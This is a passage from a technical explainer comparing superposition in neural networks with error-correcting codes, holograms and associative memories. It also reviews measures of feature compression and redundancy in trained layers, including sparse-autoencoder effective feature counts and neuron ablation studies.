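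A code below capacity still needs a good decoder. Trying every selection would take far too long, so one practical decoder identifies some columns, subtracts their contributions and continues with what remains. According to Barron and Joseph, if all columns have equal strength, this decoder is reliable only up to a threshold, which is 0.68 bits per dimension in the example, about a third of capacity. To get closer to capacity, the sender has to give some sections more power than others.

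Some codewords are also much closer together than others. With equal strengths, two codewords that differ in only one of the 1,024 columns are about 32 times closer than two that share no columns. The decoder may therefore get a small fraction of the columns wrong. Barron and Joseph fix these mistakes with a second code, which only allows selections that differ from each other in many sections.

Similar dictionaries can also compress data. In Venkataramanan and colleagues' version, the encoder finds columns whose sum is close to the list of numbers it needs to store, then stores only which columns those are. If the list has 9,216 numbers, storing it in the same 9,216 bits takes one bit per number. For Gaussian data, the best possible code at that rate leaves a mean squared error of a quarter of the variance, and these codes approach that optimum as they get longer. A sparse autoencoder does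 something similar when it replaces a network's activations with a short list of learned directions.

A code for a noisy channel needs codewords far enough apart that noise rarely turns one into another, so its rate has to stay below capacity. Compression instead needs a rate high enough to reach the required accuracy, because the codewords must be close enough together that every likely data vector has one nearby.

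### Is superposition an error-correcting code?

The comparison holds for the matrices and decoding methods, which the two fields largely share. Sums of a few overlapping directions can also protect a message, as in sparse superposition codes. But features can share dimensions without this protection, as when the Hamming matrix compresses seven bits into three. To tell whether a particular system compresses or adds redundancy, one has to know what the message is, what disturbance it must survive, and whether the input or the output is longer.

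The lengths have to be in bits. In the earlier example, a message with 50 active features takes up less than half of the bits the layer can carry, so the output could include some redundancy, while a message with 500 doesn't fit. Comparing the number of features with the number of dimensions would suggest compression in both cases, because the layer always has far more features than dimensions.

"Error" can mean interference between features or damage to the layer, and the two are easy to confuse. Borobia and colleagues describe a design by Hänni and colleagues for networks that compute with features in superposition. It alternates layers that combine features with separate layers that correct the errors caused by overlap between features. Removing this interference doesn't guarantee that the network could also cope with a deleted neuron, because the deletion can change the activations in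 ways that no combination of features would.

Designing a code also allows more freedom than training a network. Barron and Joseph could exclude selections of columns that were too similar. A network's inputs determine which combinations of features it must handle, and two inputs that call for different outputs may differ in only one feature. Training can move the directions of those features further apart, but it can't stop the two inputs from occurring.

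## What holograms and distributed memories show about damage and capacity

A piece broken off a hologram still shows the whole picture, so people who compare a neural network to a hologram usually mean that the network would survive damage. A hologram tolerates damage well when it stores a single picture. The same plate can store many pictures, but each one uses up some of the capacity that made the plate tolerant of damage.

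### How a hologram spreads an image

To make a hologram, a photographer splits a laser beam in two. One part, the reference beam, goes straight to a photographic plate. The other part lights an object, which scatters light onto the same plate. The two waves reinforce each other in some places and cancel in others, and the plate records this pattern of fine fringes. Shining the reference beam through the developed plate recreates the wave that came from the object, so a viewer looking through it sees the object in three dimensions.

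In a camera, a lens sends the light from each point of the scene to one point on the film. In a hologram of this kind, light from each point of the object reaches the whole plate, so every patch of the plate records something about every point. A fragment can therefore still show the whole object, but from fewer angles, as a smaller window would.

A fragment of a hologram loses some detail. The finest detail a hologram can resolve is roughly the wavelength of the light times the distance to the object, divided by the hologram's width. For red laser light, an object 30 centimetres away and a plate 10 centimetres wide, that is about 2 micrometres. A fragment 1 centimetre wide can resolve about 20 micrometres, which is still finer than the eye can see at that distance. The viewer therefore notices little blur, but can no longer see the object from most of the original angles.

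A square fragment with a hundredth of a holographic plate's area can resolve about a hundredth as many points as the whole plate. Most of the plate is redundant for a viewer who only wants to recognise the object, but reproducing all the recorded detail requires the whole plate.

### Many images in one medium

Multiplexing stores many holograms, in principle thousands, in the same volume of a thick light-sensitive material by giving each a reference beam at its own angle. The holograms share the material's limited range of response, so with 100 equal holograms, each gets about a hundredth of it. The light that a hologram returns depends on the square of its share, so each image is roughly 10,000 times dimmer than a single hologram using the full range. A fragment of the material returns even less light, while the detector's noise stays the same. Designers of holographic data storage still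 have to reserve some capacity for error-correcting codes.

A hologram can also work as an associative memory, in which one item retrieves another. If the plate records the light from two objects together, light from one of them later brings back a ghostly image of the other. The chemist and cognitive scientist Christopher Longuet-Higgins designed a similar device for signals in time, called the holophone, which splits a signal into frequencies and records the energy at each one. Willshaw (1971), in *Models of Distributed Associative Memory*, worked out how much noise there is when part of a signal retrieves the rest:

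signal-to-noise ratio ≈ L / (N × R)

Here L is the length of the cue, N is the length of each stored signal, and R is the number of signals stored. The ratio is the power of the signal divided by the power of the noise. Since the cue is never longer than the signal, the ratio can't exceed 1 even when the device stores only one signal. In a simulation with one signal of about 800 numbers and a cue of 400, the ratio was 0.51, close to the predicted 0.50. With ten signals of 151 numbers and a cue of 106, it was about 0.05. Recall is much cleaner if the cue is a single sharp pulse, which corresponds to a plain reference beam.

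### From holograms to simpler memories

Holograms appealed to brain researchers partly because of Karl Lashley's experiments. Lashley removed brain tissue from rats that had learned mazes and found that the harm depended on how much tissue he removed, not on where it came from. In 1963 the physicist Pieter van Heerden compared holograms to distributed memory in the brain, and the neuroscientist Karl Pribram later developed the idea.

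Willshaw, Buneman and Longuet-Higgins (1969), in *Non-Holographic Associative Memory*, argued that other devices could improve on the features that made the hologram attractive as a model of memory. They doubted that the brain could split signals into frequencies accurately enough, or overcome the noise in a hologram's recall. Van Heerden replied that no method could beat the hologram's signal-to-noise ratio by more than a factor of two. Willshaw and his colleagues answered that this figure applied to finding a known fragment in a large text, whereas theirs applied to reconstructing a missing pattern. Both sides could be right, because recognising something takes much less information than reconstructing it.

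Willshaw called a store local if each location helps to store only one message, and distributed if each location can help to store several. This definition doesn't require a message to survive the loss of a location, so a store can be distributed without being robust.

### The associative net

The simplest of these devices, the associative net, is a grid of input lines crossing output lines, with a switch at every crossing. A message is a set of M active lines. To store a pair of messages, the net turns on the switch wherever an active input line crosses an active output line, and any switch that is already on stays on.

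A user recalls the output message by activating the input message. Each output line counts the active inputs that reach it through switches that are on, and it fires if the count reaches a threshold, normally M.

Willshaw and colleagues gave an example with eight input lines, eight output lines and four stored pairs. Storing the pairs turns on 32 of the 64 switches. The last two columns of the table show what happens if the switch between input 2 and output 1 fails.

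| Input | Stored output | Recalled output | One switch broken, threshold 3 | One switch broken, threshold 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 4, 6, 7 | 3, 4, 6, 7 | 3, 4, 6, 7 | 3, 4, 6, 7, 8 |
| 2, 5, 8 | 1, 5, 7 | 1, 5, 7 | 5, 7 | 1, 5, 7 |
| 2, 4, 6 | 2, 3, 6 | 2, 3, 6 | 2, 3, 6 | 2, 3, 6 |
| 1, 3, 7 | 3, 4, 8 | 3, 4, 8 | 3, 4, 8 | 3, 4, 6, 7, 8 |

Even the intact net makes one mistake. Line 3 fires for the input 1, 2, 3 because two other pairs happened to turn on all three of the switches involved. The broken switch removes line 1 from the second pair. Lowering the threshold brings it back but also adds three wrong lines elsewhere.

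In a large net, suppose storage has turned on a fraction p of the switches. An output line that should stay silent fires by accident only if all M of the relevant switches are on, which has a probability of about pᴹ. With N output lines, the expected number of false outputs is N × pᴹ. If the designer allows one false output per recall, the information stored per switch is

log₂(p) × ln(1 − p) bits

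Storage per switch is largest when half the switches are on, at ln 2, or about 0.69 bits. A conventional memory can store at most one bit per switch. The best number of active lines per message is then log₂ N. The 0.69 figure applies only to infinitely large nets. For a net with a million lines in each direction, Willshaw and Longuet-Higgins calculated a capacity of about 1.7 billion pairs of messages with 20 active lines each, or 0.54 bits per switch.

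### What damage tolerance costs

A net loaded this fully tolerates very little damage. If 5% of the turned-on switches fail at random, a correct output line keeps all 20 of its connections only 36% of the time. With the threshold at 20, about 13 of the 20 correct lines then do not fire. Lowering the threshold to 18 recovers most of them, but about 87 wrong lines also fire.

For the memory to survive damage, the designer has to plan for it before storing anything, by storing fewer pairs and giving each message more active lines. Willshaw calculated the best design for several levels of damage, again with a million lines in each direction. The last column gives the most that any scheme could store in switches that fail this way.

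| Switches that survive | Active lines per message | Pairs stored | Bits per switch | Theoretical limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20 | 1.7 billion | 0.54 | 1.00 |
| 95% | 27 | 560 million | 0.23 | 0.86 |
| 75% | 43 | 160 million | 0.10 | 0.59 |
| 50% | 84 | 39 million | 0.044 | 0.32 |

In the design for 50% damage, a correct output line receives about 42 of its 84 inputs after the damage, while a wrong one receives about 10. A threshold of 29 separates them reliably. To get this gap, the net has to store less than a tenth as many bits.

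Some of this loss of capacity is unavoidable. Even an ideal code would have to give up 14% of its capacity to tolerate losing 5% of the switches, but the net gives up 57%. Spreading messages over shared switches does provide damage tolerance, but a well-designed code could provide the same tolerance while giving up much less capacity.

Incomplete cues do less harm than broken switches. If half of the correct input lines are missing from the cue and a tenth of the lines it contains are wrong, the net can still store 0.17 bits per switch, nearly four times as much as when half the switches fail. Willshaw and Longuet-Higgins had treated the two problems as equivalent in an earlier paper, an error the thesis corrects. When a cue is incomplete, every output line loses the same inputs, so the net can count the active input lines and lower the threshold to match. Broken switches affect each output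 line differently, and the net cannot detect which lines they affect, so they act like errors in a repetition code, while missing inputs act like erasures.

### Redundant messages in an efficient store

Willshaw concluded that the models that performed well were nonlinear and had to store "highly redundant" messages. The redundancy is in the messages before the net stores them, so this is not a claim about damage tolerance. In the large net, each message consists of a million lines, of which only 20 are on. Listing the state of every line takes a million bits, while naming the 20 active lines takes only about 340.

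In other words, the messages are sparse, and the net uses their sparsity to pack them together. Wrong output lines stay silent because it is unlikely that all 20 of their relevant switches are on. The fully loaded net therefore combines very redundant messages with a store that has little redundancy of its own. To make the store redundant as well, the designer has to leave more of the switches off, as in the lower rows of the table. (Willshaw also designed a symmetrical version of the net that stores messages without redundancy fairly efficiently, but it can't take any new messages once it has stored the first set.)

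### Folding an association into one vector

An associative net with N lines in each direction needs N² switches. In *Holographic Reduced Representations*, Plate (1995) described a way to store an association between two vectors in a single vector of the same length. Because the length stays the same, the result can become part of another association, so the method can represent nested structures such as sentences.

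The method starts from the outer product of two vectors, the grid that contains every element of one multiplied by every element of the other. The associative net stores an on-or-off version of this grid. Plate's method instead adds up the grid's diagonals, wrapping around at the edges, an operation called circular convolution. For two vectors c and x with three elements each, the result t is:

t₀ = c₀x₀ + c₁x₂ + c₂x₁
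t₁ = c₀x₁ + c₁x₀ + c₂x₂
t₂ = c₀x₂ + c₁x₁ + c₂x₀

This compresses nine products into three numbers. To recover x₀, the decoder calculates c₀t₀ + c₁t₁ + c₂t₂. The result contains x₀ multiplied by c₀² + c₁² + c₂², plus other products that average out to zero if the elements are random. With hundreds of elements, the decoder recovers a noisy but recognisable version of x. The user can store several associations in one vector by adding them, but each adds noise to the others.

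This method stores little information. In one of Plate's examples, a vector of 512 numbers stores three pairs of items chosen from 1,024 possibilities. Naming the six items takes about 60 bits, or 0.12 bits per number in the vector. By Plate's approximate formula, the chance of any decoding error is about 0.1%. Storing six pairs in the same vector would raise it to about 3%.

The decoder also needs a clean-up memory, which holds a good copy of every possible item and replaces the noisy result with the closest match. For 1,024 items of 512 numbers each, an array like the one Plate used contains over 500,000 numbers. The system's damage tolerance therefore depends partly on this separate memory staying intact, because without it, even an association that would have been easy to repair may be impossible to recover.

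In a simulation, Plate encoded the sentence "Mark ate the fish" and extracted its agent. The result had a similarity of 0.62 to "Mark" and 0.47 to the runner-up, "John". Plate then nested this sentence inside "Hunger caused Mark to eat the fish" and extracted the same agent directly. "Mark" now scored 0.27 and the runner-up 0.23, a much narrower margin. Extracting the inner sentence and cleaning it up first restored the wider margin.

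### Deleting half of a vector

Plate's method belongs to hyperdimensional computing, a field that represents items as very long random vectors and combines them by addition, multiplication and reordering. Dewulf, Stock and De Baets (2023), in *The Hyperdimensional Transform*, list four essential properties of the field: very long vectors, random elements, information spread equally over the whole vector, and robustness, which they credit to redundant representations.

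A distributed memory is clearly redundant when it stores a single item. Naming one of 1,024 items takes 10 bits, so a vector with 10,000 elements has 1,000 elements for every bit. Kanerva (2026) writes in *Autonomous Learning with High-Dimensional Computing Architecture Similar to von Neumann's* that any subset of the elements represents the same thing as the whole vector, only less precisely. But this redundancy shrinks as more items share the vector.

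Suppose K random vectors, each with n = 10,000 elements of +1 or −1, are added together. To test whether a particular vector is in the sum, the decoder multiplies the two element by element, adds up the products and divides by n. If the vector is present, the result is about 1. The other vectors add noise of about √(K/n), so the signal-to-noise ratio is about √(n/K). (This is a ratio of sizes, not of powers as in the holophone.)

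Deleting half the elements divides this ratio by √2, no matter how many vectors are in the sum. The effect on recall depends on the ratio before the deletion. The table is for a decoder that is given the positions of the missing elements, tests 100,000 candidate vectors, and uses the threshold that gives the fewest total mistakes.

| Vectors in the sum | Elements left | Signal-to-noise ratio | Stored vectors found | False matches |
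|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 | 10 | 100 | 0 |
| 100 | 5,000 | 7.1 | 99 or 100 | 0 or 1 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 3.2 | about 550 | about 120 |
| 1,000 | 5,000 | 2.2 | about 170 | about 75 |

With 100 vectors, the sum had far more margin than decoding required, and losing half the elements caused about one mistake. With 1,000 vectors, the decoder failed to recover almost half of them even before the damage, and recovered only about a sixth after it. The information is spread equally over the elements in both cases, so spreading alone can't explain the difference.

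The decoder also has to adjust to the damage. If the missing elements are set to zero and the decoder goes on dividing by 10,000, a stored vector gives a result of about 0.5 instead of 1. With the old threshold of about 0.57, the decoder would find only about 16 of the 100 vectors, although the damaged sum contains enough information to recover nearly all of them. A decoder that ranks the candidates instead of using a fixed threshold would avoid this problem. (Subtracting each vector as the decoder finds it could also improve on the results in the table.)

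Kanerva assumes a much lighter load, about ten vectors in a working memory of 10,000 dimensions, based partly on the limits of human short-term memory. Kanerva also notes that vectors decoded from a sum are noisy and need to be cleaned up before further use.

Much heavier loads are possible when the decoding task is easier. Kanerva describes a program that identifies languages from about a million bytes of text in each of 21 languages. It turns every sequence of three letters into a vector with 10,000 elements and adds all the vectors for a language into one profile. The program then matched 97.3% of 21,000 test sentences to the correct language. It only has to choose the closest of 21 profiles, which can be specified in less than five bits, without recovering individual letter sequences from any profile.

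### Are language models holographic memories?

Some writers describe large language models as holographic memories. In this comparison, the weights are the photographic plate, training superimposes all the texts on them, and the prompt is the reference beam that retrieves a text. The evidence supports some parts of this comparison better than others.

The best-supported claim is that texts share storage. A language model uses the same weights to process many texts, and training on one text changes weights that also affect others. This makes its memory distributed in Willshaw's sense, but a distributed memory is not necessarily robust to damage. A fully loaded associative net is also distributed, and it loses most of a message when 5% of its active switches fail.

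Language models can also recall from a cue, continuing some passages from their training data when given the opening words. This doesn't require anything like a hologram, since the associative net retrieves one message from another using ordinary switches, and a conventional computer memory can do the same if the cue is exact.

There is also good evidence that networks represent features along overlapping directions, as in the toy models of Elhage and colleagues. But this evidence is about the activations for one input at a time, while the hologram comparison is about how the weights store texts. A network's features could overlap heavily in its activations even if it depends on a few particular weights to recall a given passage.

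The most important claim for robustness is that every part of the model contains a faint version of the whole. If this were true, removing random weights would make all stored passages fade together, as all the images in a shared hologram do. The comparison with a hologram is not evidence for this, but pruning trained networks can test it. Many models use every weight to process every word, but this doesn't establish the claim, because a weight can take part in the calculation without making any difference to a particular passage.

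The formulas for these simpler memories don't apply to language models either. The ratio √(n/K) assumes that K random vectors are added with equal strength and that the decoder reads them with a single weighted sum. Training a language model adjusts the weights of many nonlinear layers together to reduce prediction errors, and it can store a passage that appears thousands of times much more strongly than one that appears once. Using the number of weights as n and the number of training texts as K would not give a meaningful estimate of how much damage the model can survive.

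## Measuring how far a layer compresses

Researchers must estimate a trained layer's features before they can measure how far it compresses them, and errors in the estimate carry over into the measurement. Small models trained on synthetic features avoid this problem because the researcher chose the features and can read their directions from the weights.

### When the features are known

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, define a feature's capacity as the fraction of a dimension it has to itself. If wᵢ is the direction of feature i, its capacity is

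Cᵢ = (wᵢ · wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)²

The sum runs over all features, including i. A feature perpendicular to all the others has a capacity of 1, and a feature the layer doesn't represent has a capacity of 0. The capacities can't add up to more than the layer's width.

In an antipodal pair, each direction has a squared overlap of 1 with itself and 1 with its partner, so each feature has a capacity of 1/(1 + 1) = ½. In a pentagon of five evenly spaced directions, each direction has a squared overlap of 0.095 with each of the two directions 72 degrees away and 0.655 with each of the two 144 degrees away. The total, including 1 for itself, is 1 + 2(0.095) + 2(0.655) = 2.5, so each feature has a capacity of 1/2.5 = 0.4.

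The table compares several arrangements of directions in a plane. The last column gives the measure from *SynthSAEBench* (2026), which is the average of each direction's largest overlap with any other, ignoring sign.

| Arrangement | Features per dimension | Capacity of each | Total capacity | Mean largest overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two perpendicular directions | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Three at 120 degrees | 1.5 | ⅔ | 2 | 0.5 |
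| Two antipodal pairs, perpendicular to each other | 2 | ½ | 2 | 1 |
| Two perpendicular directions, two features on each | 2 | ½ | 2 | 1 |
| Pentagon | 2.5 | 0.4 | 2 | 0.81 |

The total capacity is 2 in every row, so you can't use it to tell how many features share the plane. *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters* (2025) uses the total to compare networks of different widths on a logic task. That is reasonable when the number of features is fixed, because a higher total then means more capacity per feature. The largest overlap is misleading in another way, because it ranks the antipodal pairs as more crowded than the pentagon.

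None of these measures distinguishes the antipodal pairs, which a ReLU decoder can read, from two features on each direction, which no decoder can read. Capacity is the same in both cases because it squares the overlaps, which removes their sign. Scherlis and colleagues note that if the features are independent and have equal variance, Cᵢ is also the squared correlation between a feature and a linear readout along its own direction. Capacity therefore describes what a linear readout can do, without anything a nonlinear decoder adds.

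Shi and colleagues propose a measure that includes the decoder. Their packing degree is the largest number of overlapping features that a single decoder of a stated type can read to a stated accuracy, divided by the width. In the earlier example of two features sharing one neuron, with each active 1% of the time, the ReLU decoder explains 98.99% of each feature's variance. The packing degree is 2 if the required accuracy is 98%, and 0 if it is 99%. With a linear decoder it is 0 for any requirement above 50%. (Because the definition only counts overlapping features, a layer that gives every feature its own perpendicular direction also scores 0.)

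Even when the features are known, they can overlap without a shortage of dimensions. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained toy models with 20 features and 20 dimensions, enough for each feature to have its own. When each feature was absent from 99% of inputs, about 82% of the features still appeared to share dimensions after 1,500 training steps, but none did after 8,000. Rare features appear in few training batches, so the model takes longer to separate them.

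Measured capacity also depends on the exact formula. Bal's version leaves out a normalisation and gives about 0.08 per feature for a model with 160 features in 20 dimensions, which Bal treats as a separate regime of "diffuse sharing". The formula of Scherlis and colleagues gives about 0.11 for the same model, close to the 0.125 each feature would get if the 20 dimensions were divided evenly.

### From activations to an effective number of features

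For layers with unknown features, *Superposition as Lossy Compression* estimates a count from a sparse autoencoder's learned directions, called latents. Standard methods such as principal component analysis can't do this job, because they never find more directions than the layer has neurons. The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the network on inputs that resemble its training data and record the layer's activations. In an image network that applies the same filters at every position, treat each position as a separate sample and use the number of filters as the width.
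2. Train a sparse autoencoder on the activations. This requires choosing a dictionary size and a sparsity penalty, which discourages large total activation. The paper mostly uses four latents per neuron and a penalty of 0.1.
3. Add up each latent's activation over all the inputs, and divide by the total for all latents. This gives each latent a share pᵢ.
4. Compute the entropy of the shares, H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, and from it the number of effective features, F = eᴴ.
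5. Divide F by the number of neurons. The paper counts any result above 1 as superposition.

Suppose a layer has two neurons, and an autoencoder with five latents gives total activations of 40, 30, 20, 10 and 0. The shares are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, and their entropy is 1.28. The number of effective features is therefore F = e^1.28 ≈ 3.6, or 1.8 per neuron. If the four active latents had equal shares, F would be exactly 4.

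Entropy is one of several possible measures. Counting the latents that ever activate gives 4 in this example, and another common measure of diversity, one divided by the sum of the squared shares, gives 3.3. Entropy falls between the two because it gives rare latents partial weight. It also treats strength and frequency as interchangeable, so a latent active on 1% of inputs at strength 10 gets the same share as one active on 10% of inputs at strength 1.

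### Tests on toy models

The measure was tested on 100 toy models that squeeze 20 features through 5 neurons, with sparsity ranging from almost none to almost total. Reference values were calculated from the models' own weights. F was then computed from autoencoders with 40 latents, trained on the activations alone. The two sets of values had a correlation of 0.94. An older measure, the sum of the squared weights divided by the number of neurons, worked on the toy models' weights but failed on the autoencoders', giving values between 0.1 and 0.7 where the reference values ran from 1 to 4.

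This is good evidence that F can rank toy models by how many features they pack in. It is weaker evidence that F's absolute values are correct, because an estimate that was always double the true value would have the same correlation. The reference values also come from weights, so the test doesn't check how many features a decoder could read back.

The paper also tests whether F simply grows with the size of the autoencoder's dictionary, which ranged from 32 to 1,024 latents. The test network had 64 hidden neurons and had to tell whether a selected group of four bits, out of three such groups, contained an odd number of 1s. With a penalty of 0.1 or more, F levelled off. With a penalty of 0.01, it kept growing as the autoencoder split single features among more and more latents. A penalty of 10 suppressed the features altogether.

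A plateau is reassuring, but its height still depends on the autoencoder's settings. Bal trained autoencoders with 128 latents on one toy layer whose 8 neurons represented 22 features. Some of the autoencoders used a sparsity penalty, while others kept only a fixed number of the most active latents. Bal counted a feature as recovered if some latent's direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 with it.

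| Autoencoder setting | Latents active per input | Reconstruction error | Features recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty 0.003 | 14.7 | 0.0031 | 15% |
| Penalty 0.03 | 7.9 | 0.0052 | 27% |
| Penalty 0.1 | 4.4 | 0.0143 | 77% |
| Keep the top 13 | 12.9 | 0.0003 | 11% |
| Keep the top 4 | 4.0 | 0.0106 | 100% |

The autoencoder with the lowest reconstruction error recovered the fewest features. Only about one of the 22 features was active on an average input, so the less sparse autoencoders had many spare latents that could fit the activations in other ways. Choosing the settings that minimise reconstruction error can therefore produce a precise value of F for the wrong set of features.

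### What F counts

*Superposition as Lossy Compression* interprets F as the smallest number of neurons that could carry the features without interference. It bases this on Shannon's source coding theorem, which concerns how many digits it takes to name items drawn one at a time with given probabilities. If the shares are treated as those probabilities, eᴴ is the number of equally likely items that would be as hard to predict. An appendix to the paper accordingly calls F an effective alphabet size. Naming one letter from an alphabet of F letters takes log₂ F bits, but this doesn't directly give a number of neurons.

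F can be far below the number of neurons needed to avoid interference. Suppose one latent has 90% of the activation and 99 others split the remaining 10% equally. F is then about 2.2, but 100 perpendicular directions need 100 dimensions, however rarely some of the features are active. An F above 1 per neuron also doesn't necessarily mean that information is lost. The three directions at 120 degrees give 1.5 per neuron when their features have equal shares, even if a ReLU decoder can recover every input exactly.

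F isn't a count of bits either, because the shares don't record which latents are active together. Ivanitskiy and colleagues count the possible patterns of active features, which is closer to counting messages. The table counts these patterns for eight latents that always have the same strength when active, assuming all allowed patterns are equally likely.

| Latents active on each input | Possible patterns | Bits per input | F |
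|---|---|---|---|
| All eight | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| Exactly one | 8 | 3 | 8 |
| At most two | 37 | 5.2 | 8 |
| Any combination | 256 | 8 | 8 |

In the first row, the layer carries no information because its activations never change. The entropy of the shares equals the information per input only in the second row, because each message there consists of a single latent. F measures how evenly activation is spread over the latents. Determining whether a layer is close to its capacity still requires the earlier comparison of bits needed with bits available.

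The paper recommends comparing values of F between networks measured with the same settings, rather than reading a single value as a literal feature count. This is sensible, but the comparison can still mislead if those autoencoder settings suit one network better than the other.

### Results on trained networks

An experiment on two simple tasks, reversing and sorting short sequences, comes closest to testing F against a real capacity limit. It used Tracr, which compiles human-readable code into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. The compiled network for reversal had 45 dimensions but only about 12 effective features, or 0.3 per dimension. The one for sorting had about 10 effective features. As the activations were forced through fewer and fewer dimensions, the ratio of features to dimensions rose towards 1 and stayed there, with F falling in step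 with the width until the network could no longer do the task. Transformers trained from scratch on the same tasks behaved the same way.

The paper suggests that F never rose above 1 in these networks because their features are active on most inputs, and superposition needs sparsity. If so, the experiment supports F when each feature needs roughly its own dimension. It can't validate values above 1, which are supposed to indicate superposition.

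F also responds to changes during training. In grokking, a network first memorises its training examples and only much later learns a rule that works on new ones. In one experiment, a small network learned to add numbers modulo 53 after training on 40% of the possible pairs. F dropped sharply when the network began to generalise, which fits the idea that the network replaced many memorised cases with a more compact method. F correlated at 0.91 with the local learning coefficient, which estimates a solution's complexity from how the loss changes when the weights move slightly. But this was a single training run, and two quantities that both fall during training will tend to correlate anyway.

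The largest network measured was Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters. The measurement used existing autoencoders with 32,768 latents for each 512-dimensional site, and the results settled after about 20,000 text samples. The model's MLP layers, which process each token separately, had the most effective features, and its attention layers, which move information between tokens, had the fewest. F rose in the early layers, fell in the middle and rose again near the end.

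The peak was in the second MLP layer (labelled 1, since the count starts at 0), where about 21,000 latents were active at least once. The paper's text gives F as 5,600 there, or 11 per neuron, but a figure caption gives 10,000, or about 20 per neuron. The pattern across layers is therefore more useful than either number. (The paper also reports that dropout lowers F, and that adversarial training can raise or lower it.)

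### How the measure goes wrong

Most problems with F come from the autoencoder, and some are easy to spot.

| Problem | Effect on F | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Latents that never activate ("dead" latents) | Too low if features go without a latent | Much of the dictionary is unused, and F rises when better training revives it |
| Several latents for one feature | Too high | F keeps growing with the dictionary |
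| Unsuitable sparsity penalty | Too high if weak, too low if strong | F changes a lot between nearby penalties |
| Poor reconstruction | Unreliable, often too low | The autoencoder leaves much of the variance unexplained |
| Dictionary size reported as a feature count | Not an estimate of F | The number is one the researcher chose |

A dead latent has a share of zero, so it doesn't affect F directly, but it could have represented a feature that the autoencoder now misses. Shi and colleagues cite a study in which up to 90% of the latents in large autoencoders were dead without special training methods, and another in which only about 12 million of 34 million latents for the language model Claude 3 Sonnet ever activated.

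Duplicated latents raise F. In the example with shares of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, replacing the largest latent with two identical ones at half the strength raises F from 3.6 to 4.7, although the layer hasn't changed. Duplicating every latent this way would double F. Training doesn't necessarily prevent this. Shi and colleagues describe a source with only two features for which a dictionary of 1,000 random latents scores better on the training objective than the best dictionary of two.

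Poor reconstruction is a warning sign, but good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that the latents are right. Shi and colleagues review another experiment, which tested whether autoencoders with 3,200 latents could recover 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions. Two common designs explained about 67% of the variance, yet only 3 of the 3,200 directions had a close match among the latents.

The size of the dictionary also sets an upper limit on F. The benchmark in *SynthSAEBench* has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, or 21 per dimension, but its autoencoders have only 4,096 latents, so F could not exceed 5.3 per dimension however well they were trained.

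A useful check would be to fit the same autoencoder to Gaussian noise with the same width and number of samples. Noise has no sparse features, but its activation should be spread fairly evenly across the latents, which would put F close to the number of live latents. With four latents per neuron, F could then be nearly four times the layer's width even though nothing is in superposition. An F above the layer's width is therefore convincing evidence of superposition only if it differs clearly from the value for noise and stays roughly the same when the dictionary grows.

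## Measuring how much redundancy a network holds

The usual way to look for redundancy is to remove part of a network and see whether anything gets worse. If nothing does, the part may have held a spare copy, been idle, or held a check that matters only when another part fails. Suppose two neurons store independent bits, a and b. A third neuron is idle, copies a, or stores their parity, which is 1 if a and b differ and 0 if they match. The table assumes a decoder that knows how the neurons are related and which one is missing.

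| Third neuron | Delete the third | Delete the first | Delete the second | Read the third alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | nothing lost | a lost | b lost | reveals nothing |
| Copy of a | nothing lost | nothing lost | b lost | reveals a |
| Parity of a and b | nothing lost | nothing lost | nothing lost | reveals nothing |

Deleting the third neuron is harmless whether it is idle, duplicates another neuron's content, or holds a parity bit for error protection, so deleting it alone can't distinguish these cases. Reading the third neuron by itself identifies the copy, but a parity bit looks as uninformative as an idle neuron. To tell all three apart, researchers also have to delete the other neurons, separately and in combination.

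*State Stream Transformer (SST) V2* (2026) gives an example of idle neurons in a 64-neuron network that reads a language model's activations. Zeroing 54 of the neurons together left the network's accuracy unchanged at 117 out of 198 questions. The 54 can't have been backing each other up, since losing all of them didn't lower accuracy. They probably weren't backups for the other ten either, because those ten supplied 93% of the output signal.

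Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, found redundancy in Llama-3.1-8B. After "an", six neurons, each in a different layer, make the model favour words that start with a vowel. The researchers switched off all the other MLP neurons in those layers, except four that matter for many kinds of text, and tested all 64 combinations of the six being on or off. They measured the change in the model's predictions with KL divergence, which is zero if the predictions stay the same.

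| Neurons removed | Mean KL divergence |
|---|---|
| None | 0.06 |
| Any one | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| Those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| Those in layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
| All six | 4.56 |

Tested one at a time, all six neurons would look idle. They aren't exact copies, since some do more than others, but several combinations of two can do most of the work. Other groups have no such protection. In one that copies a name from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. (Components outside a group can also take over after a deletion, which makes these tests harder to interpret.)

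### Three neurons and one bit

The parity neuron in the first table protects the message because the message is a and b. Parity has the opposite effect when it is the message. Suppose three neurons store a single bit. Each can hold a copy of it, or two can hold random bits while the third is set so that the parity of all three equals the message. With copies, any one neuron reveals the bit, so the message survives the loss of two. With parity, any two neurons together reveal nothing about the message, so losing one destroys it. Both schemes are distributed, and both store one bit across the three neurons.

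Partial information decomposition distinguishes these cases. It splits the information that two sources, X₁ and X₂, provide about a target Y into redundant information, which either source provides, unique information, which only one of them provides, and synergistic information, which takes both. The parts add up as follows, where I is the number of bits that the sources reveal about the target:

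I(Y; X₁) = redundant + unique to X₁
I(Y; X₂) = redundant + unique to X₂
I(Y; X₁, X₂) = redundant + unique to X₁ + unique to X₂ + synergistic

The three equations have four unknowns, so measuring the information on the left isn't enough to solve them. Suppose the target is a pair of bits. In one network, each of two neurons stores one of the bits. In another, both neurons store the first bit, and each also stores a random bit, chosen so that the parity of the two random bits is the second target bit. In both networks, each neuron carries one bit of information about the target and the pair carries two. But all the information in the first network is unique, while the second has one redundant bit and one synergistic bit. If a neuron fails, the second network always keeps the first target bit, whereas the first network could lose either.

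Researchers therefore have to add a definition of redundancy, but they haven't agreed on one. The number of terms also grows from 4 with two sources to 18 with three and 7,579 with five, so a full decomposition isn't practical for a whole layer.

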